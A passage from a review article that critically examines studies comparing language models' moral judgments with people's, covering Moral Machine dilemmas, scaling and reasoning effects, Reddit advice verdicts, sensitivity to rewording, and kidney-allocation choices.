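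This also affects Takemoto's conclusion that models are uncompromising. A person who always saved humans over pets would have an AMCE of 1 for species, as a model might, and nobody would call that person less human than average. It would be fairer to compare how extreme models are with how extreme individual respondents are, but none of these studies does so. An extreme AMCE is a fault if a model is meant to reflect the spread of opinion, as Jin and colleagues want, but it is less obviously a fault in a system that has to make one decision per crash.

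A model's score can also depend on which human value it is compared with. Takemoto's chart shows each model's average preference for sparing more characters, over dilemmas with one to four extra lives, but marks the human preference for four extra lives, which is larger than the human average of 0.51. In one comparison, bin Ahmad and Takemoto give the human figure as 0.7, which may be the same value. A model with an AMCE of 0.7 would match people exactly if the reference were 0.7, but would be 0.19 too high if it were 0.51.

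A worldwide average is also a poor reference for a model told to answer as a particular kind of person. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* measures the usual nine preferences for models with assigned personas. If a model playing an elderly conservative differs from the world average, it may be imitating elderly conservatives well or badly, and we can only tell which by comparing its answers with data from that group.

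### Reasoning models and the 2026 studies

The largest of these tests appeared in January 2026. For *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto compared 75 model configurations, from 270 million to a trillion parameters. Distance from people fell with size S according to a power law:

distance ∝ S^(−0.10)

The preferences of a model ten times as large are about 21 percent closer to people's, and halving the distance takes a model roughly a thousand times as large. Size explained half of the variation in this distance, and release date explained no more of it once Takemoto accounted for size. However, 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which is a short period for detecting a trend and leaves out most of today's strongest models.

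Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, matched human preferences more closely than other models of the same size. The advantage was greatest for small models. If size in Takemoto's formula is in billions of parameters, reasoning reduces the distance from human preferences by about 31 percent at one billion parameters and 10 percent at 100 billion.

Takemoto takes these results as evidence that moral judgment improves with scale. However, the methods section cites the 2023 study for how scenarios were generated and doesn't mention balancing the options. With the original generator, a model that always gives the same label would be at a distance of more than 2 from people, compared with about 1.1 if the options were balanced. Oh and Demberg found that larger models depended less on labels and format. Some of the improvement with size could therefore come from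 larger models responding to the dilemma instead of repeating a label, and the same may be true of reasoning. Rerunning a few small and large models with balanced options would show how much of the trend remains.

The best-supported of the earlier conclusions are that models prefer sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Llama 3.1's answers on these two attributes changed least with the format, and Jin and colleagues' balanced test also found that models usually spared humans. There is also good evidence that larger models answer more consistently, although Oh and Demberg tested only four models for this. The earlier finding that models prefer large people over athletes no longer holds, and the figures on sparing passengers or pedestrians need new data. The claim that reasoning makes a model's answers more like people's is plausible, but it relies on the same doubtful scenarios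 as the power law.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests the effect of reasoning in a more controlled way, by comparing the instant and thinking modes of five leading models. Its dilemmas include trolley cases, pandemic triage and autonomous weapons, and some versions differ only in a detail, such as whether a person is an "immigrant" or a "citizen". Its conclusions cover only whether the answers change, not which answer is right.

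It also warns that its scenarios may end up in the training data of later models, which would make them useless as a fresh test. The Moral Machine has had this problem for longer, because the human results have been public since 2018. Jin and colleagues generated new dilemmas so that models could not have seen the exact text, but a model may still have learned from news reports that people spare the young.

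## How far do models match people on everyday and medical dilemmas?

On forum posts, as on the Moral Machine, a model can agree with the majority every time and still give a poor picture of what people think. Suppose that readers of a forum judge four posts, and that researchers put each post to two models 100 times:

| Post | Readers who find the conduct acceptable | "Acceptable" answers, Model A | "Acceptable" answers, Model B |
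|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 100% | 65% |
| 3 | 55% | 100% | 45% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 45% |
| Majority labels matched | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Average gap | | 30 points | 6 points |

Model A wins if the score uses majority labels, and Model B wins if it uses label distributions.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, scored models against the distribution of readers' verdicts. They collected 22,451 dilemmas posted on r/AmItheAsshole in the second half of 2024, with 684,360 replies. They kept each reader's verdict instead of only the most popular one, but dropped verdicts that blamed everybody or nobody or asked for more information. They say the remaining two verdicts make up 98.6 percent of the total, but the shares they give, 63 and 27 percent, add up to only 90.

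Language models are trained on much of Reddit and might have memorised the verdicts. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite each post without the forum's jargon, then asked it three times whether the rewritten post came from the forum. They kept only the 7 percent of posts that it never attributed to the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 each.

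Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as readers had. The models' share of "acceptable" answers differed from the readers' by an average of 23 to 25 percentage points for three OpenAI models, 29 to 33 for three Claude models and 31 to 34 for the other four. The gap was small where at least 90 percent of readers agreed. On the most divisive posts, it reached about 34 points for the OpenAI models, which tended to give the same verdict each time, usually "acceptable".

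The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of consensus, from 50–60 percent up to 90–100 percent. A model that always gave the majority verdict would miss the readers' distribution by about 45 points in the lowest band and 5 in the highest, or 25 on average. A model that split its answers evenly on every dilemma would also average 25, because it would miss by 5 points in the lowest band and 45 in the highest. GPT-4o mini, at 25, was therefore no closer to the readers' distribution than a model that never read the posts. A panel that pooled several models' answers did slightly better, at 22. Telling models to answer as forum users of a particular age and gender did not help.

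The newest models in the study date from around the start of 2025, so it can't show how today's models would do.

As with the Moral Machine, whether such a gap is a fault depends on what the model is for. A model that gives advice and matched a 55–45 split by varying its answers would tell 55 of every 100 people with the same problem that they had behaved acceptably, and the other 45 that they had not. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that users often see only one reply, and suggest that this reply could set out several views.

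### The values that models mention

Russo and colleagues also asked the models for reasons and compared them with the readers' comments. A program picked out the values expressed in each text, and the researchers grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models' top ten made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for the people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of the people's.

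Some of this difference is expected, because thousands of commenters wrote the human reasons and ten models wrote the others. The result describes what models write when asked to justify a verdict, which may differ from what produced the verdict.

The proposed remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, has three steps:

1. For each topic, estimate how often commenters appeal to each of the 60 values.
2. For each answer that the model will give, draw a few values at random, with the common ones more likely, and give each a weight.
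3. Put these values in the prompt and ask the model to judge the dilemma by them.

The average gap fell from the panel's 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on divisive dilemmas. The top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3 percent. Profiles based on six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, did not improve the results, so the detail of the 60 values seems to matter.

There are two reasons to treat the 5-point figure with some caution. First, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss an even split by about 7 points on average if it gave 32 answers, just as 32 coin tosses seldom produce exactly 16 heads. So either the divisive dilemmas had many more verdicts than average, or something else made the match closer than random draws allow. Second, the researchers estimated the value frequencies from all the comments, including those on the dilemmas they used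 for testing. A fair test would take the values from one set of posts and the dilemmas from another.

### Retelling the same story

When Russo and colleagues rewrote the posts to hide their origin, they may have changed the models' verdicts too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measures how often rewriting a post changes a model's verdict. Its dataset of 2,939 posts excludes deleted posts, announcements and anything under 1,000 characters, so the results don't cover quarrels described in a few lines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all preserved the central conflict. The study's researchers then tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, and for some posts they also changed the instructions.

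| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (posts on which three identical runs disagreed) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short addition meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| The post retold without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| The model explains before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to the system prompt, which precedes the conversation | 22.5% |
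| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

The researchers treat the effect of trivial edits as noise. This is doubtful for GPT-4.1. Its verdicts varied on only 3.9 percent of posts when the text stayed the same, but 7.3 percent of its verdicts changed after a trivial edit.

The researchers call the retellings "point-of-view" changes and conclude that models respond to narrative perspective. But one retelling kept the first person and removed only the forum's style and usual closing question. It still changed 21.3 percent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 percent for the third-person version. Most of the effect must therefore come from losing the forum's language, or from the rewriting itself, not from the change of narrator.

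Additions meant to sway the judge could have the opposite effect. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea even though it makes her anxious. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

The study concludes that how researchers ask for a verdict matters more than anything else they varied. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The tests of different instructions used equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, which overrepresented the "everyone" and "no one" verdicts that change most easily. When researchers didn't instruct the models to judge, they had another model classify the free-form advice. Two people who did the same classification agreed on only 66 percent of replies, so some of the 55 percent are probably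 disagreements about what a reply meant.

The study measures how often retelling a post changes a model's verdict. It doesn't measure how often the model agrees with the forum, but the rate of change limits how far that agreement could shift. If a model agreed with the forum on 80 percent of the original posts and a retelling changed 24 percent of its verdicts, its new agreement could be anywhere from 56 to 96 percent. Human readers didn't judge the retold posts, so the study can't show that people would have changed their verdicts less often.

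Saim and Jiang ran a related test that included people and some newer models. They added an emotion to short descriptions of conduct, for example by putting "Feeling joy" in front of a sentence about buying a puppy from a breeder. On a seven-point scale of acceptability, positive emotions raised the ratings of Qwen3 8B, a small model, by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. Human annotators showed no systematic shift. The ratings of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash moved much less than those of the small models, so this weakness may fade as models improve. Sensitivity to retelling or to instructions may not, since four reasoning models in the fragility study still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts.

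### Changing the facts that matter

A good judge should ignore trivial details but respond to important ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) varies features of dilemmas that are known to affect people's judgments. In one dilemma, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill a gang's leader. One variation adds that the killing could prevent further deaths, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages "your family".

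The dilemmas come from MoralChoice, a dataset by Nino Scherrer and colleagues with 680 ambiguous scenarios, each with two possible actions. Sauter and Schirmer kept the 544 in which annotators agreed that exactly one action breaks the moral rule at stake. They removed 65 in which neither action breaks it, 29 in which both do, and 42 on which the annotators disagreed. This selection gives "breaking the rule" a clear meaning but excludes dilemmas in which both actions break it. Another 242 scenarios had no suitable variation, which left 302. Nearly half of the emotional variations concern killing or breaking the law, and none concern cheating.

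The researchers asked 22 models each question 60 times, in three formats and with the options in both orders, which avoids the artefacts that spoiled some of the Moral Machine tests. In the original scenarios, 19 of the 22 usually kept to the rule. The variations typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. The tests, from November 2025, included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

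A group of 132 people, mostly young Europeans, answered 20 of the scenarios. Personal relationships shifted their choices by 12.2 points, emotional details by 10.5 and better consequences by 8.3, whereas models on average responded most to consequences. The human ranking is uncertain because, if the survey spread its four versions evenly, each average is based on about 660 answers, and chance alone could produce a difference of four points.

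Sauter and Schirmer also conclude that a model can match people on the original scenarios without responding as they do to new details. GPT-4o mini gave the same kind of answer as people in 65 percent of the original scenarios, the best result among the models they list. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, did so in only 35 percent, but its shifts after emotional and consequentialist changes followed people's more closely. Their conclusion is plausible, but with 20 scenarios a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlations with people's shifts, between 0.09 and 0.40, are compatible with no relationship.

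### Who should get the kidney?

Medical dilemmas allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can give models the same short profiles that people have already judged. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues reused two sets of human answers about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. One set comes from McElfresh and colleagues' surveys on indecision, and the other from *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), a paper by Rachel Freedman and colleagues on exchanges between patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them.

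The team, led from Penn State University, presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In *Who gets the kidney?*, the university's account of the study, Fetzer (2026) notes that the human participants had no specified medical training. The study therefore compares models with the public, not with transplant doctors.

The 2025 preprint covers eight models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. EcoAvant's *IA y trasplante de riñón* (2026) reports nine, including GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek. Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025.

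When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally matched the human majority in choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched people less well on dependents. Most people chose the patient with more family members to support, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models matched people when only the number of dependents differed, but not when age and drinking varied too.

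The second set of answers shows how people and models weigh one attribute against another. It uses eight patient profiles that combine two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Each of 289 people judged all 28 pairs, and each model did so in 30 separate runs. Models and people agreed on the top two profiles and the bottom two. In between, people tended to put age first but made exceptions, and might choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. Several models always followed a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

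Dickerson and colleagues also write that every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro prioritised drinking over age. That can't be right if the DeepSeek models always chose by age. It is safer to conclude that many models based their choices on a single attribute, which varied between models.

### Do models ever hesitate?

In the first set of kidney questions, people departed from the most common answer 17.3 percent of the time, while the models departed from their own most common answers between 0.2 and 6.3 percent of the time. But this compares disagreement among dozens of people with variation across repeated runs of a single model. A fairer comparison is with how often individuals go against their own usual choice, which Boerstler and colleagues' respondents did about 12 to 14 percent of the time on contested pairs. Models still look steadier than people on hard cases, but the gap is smaller than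 in the first comparison.

There is stronger evidence that models are less willing than people to express indecision. In McElfresh and colleagues' survey, people who could toss a coin did so in 30 percent of answers. Models given the same option almost never used it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so far less than people. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin with four statements, "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", and the models still rarely declined to choose.

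Harvard University's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another study. Chatbots rated tragic trade-offs as very difficult but made the same decision in almost every trial, always putting human safety above the environment, education and employment. David Kidd, who commented on the research for the university, concludes that their ambivalence is "purely superficial". Uniform choices alone don't prove this, since a parent might find it agonising to choose between a child's safety and a job but still choose the child every time.

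Training can change this behaviour. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) four small open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people, then tested how well the models predicted 10 more answers from each person.

| Predictor | Two options | With a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Four models before fine-tuning | 54–58% | 41–46% |
| Four models after fine-tuning | 69–77% | 56–66% |
| Decision tree trained on the same answers | 78% | 64% |

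The fine-tuned models did toss coins, but more than 60 percent of their tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of people's tosses. The researchers see this as a failure to learn subtle human preferences. Much of this error may be unavoidable, because the prompt described the patients but not the person whose answer the model had to predict. If people tossed a coin at random in 30 percent of answers, a model that also tossed at random 30 percent of the time would miss 70 percent of their tosses, and 70 percent of its own tosses would be in cases where the person had made a choice. A simple decision tree predicted people's answers about as well as the best language model, so these questions don't require a language model.

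### Where agreement has been close

The best-known evidence of close agreement is a 2023 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, repeated the comparison on 30 of the scenarios with GPT-3.5 and three newer models: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99, so the original finding was replicated.

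The models' high correlation with people's ratings is less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios are easy to sort into good and bad. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), people's average ratings of the 30 scenarios were all either above 2 or below −1.9. A program that gave +1 to every good act and −1 to every bad one would also reach a correlation of 0.99 with these averages. The result is evidence that models can distinguish good acts, such as returning a lost briefcase, from bad ones, such as starting a false rumour, but it doesn't show that they rank the acts within each group as people do.

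Schröder and colleagues then altered the meaning of each scenario by changing a few words or a single letter. About half of their 374 participants rated the original versions, and the rest rated the new ones.

| Original and change | People's average rating | GPT-4o mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", changed to "to shave him" | −2.9 to 0.5 | −3.9 to −3.8 |
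| Campaigned to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners, changed to "rightfully" | 2.6 to −1.4 | 3.9 to 3.8 |
| Set traps to kill "stray cats", changed to "rats" | −2.8 to 1.2 | −4.0 to −1.6 |

When the sentences were changed, people's ratings moved by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by 0.4. On the new versions, the correlation with people's ratings fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the original sentences correlated almost as well with people's ratings of the new ones (0.52), so giving it the new versions barely improved the match.

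Some of the new sentences are absurd, such as one about closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", and people disagreed more about them. But each average rating comes from nearly 200 people, so noise in the ratings can't explain the drop. The failure is the reverse of the one in the fragility study, where verdicts changed although the conflict stayed the same.

Schröder and colleagues infer that language models respond to similar wording rather than similar meaning. This fits the two GPT models better than Llama and Centaur, whose answers moved by about 1.2 points and matched people's better because they took the changes into account. All four models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones are likely to be better at noticing a single altered word. Researchers who want to use a model in place of human participants should still check it against people on the new questions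 first, because a model can match people closely on familiar, clear-cut cases and poorly on others.
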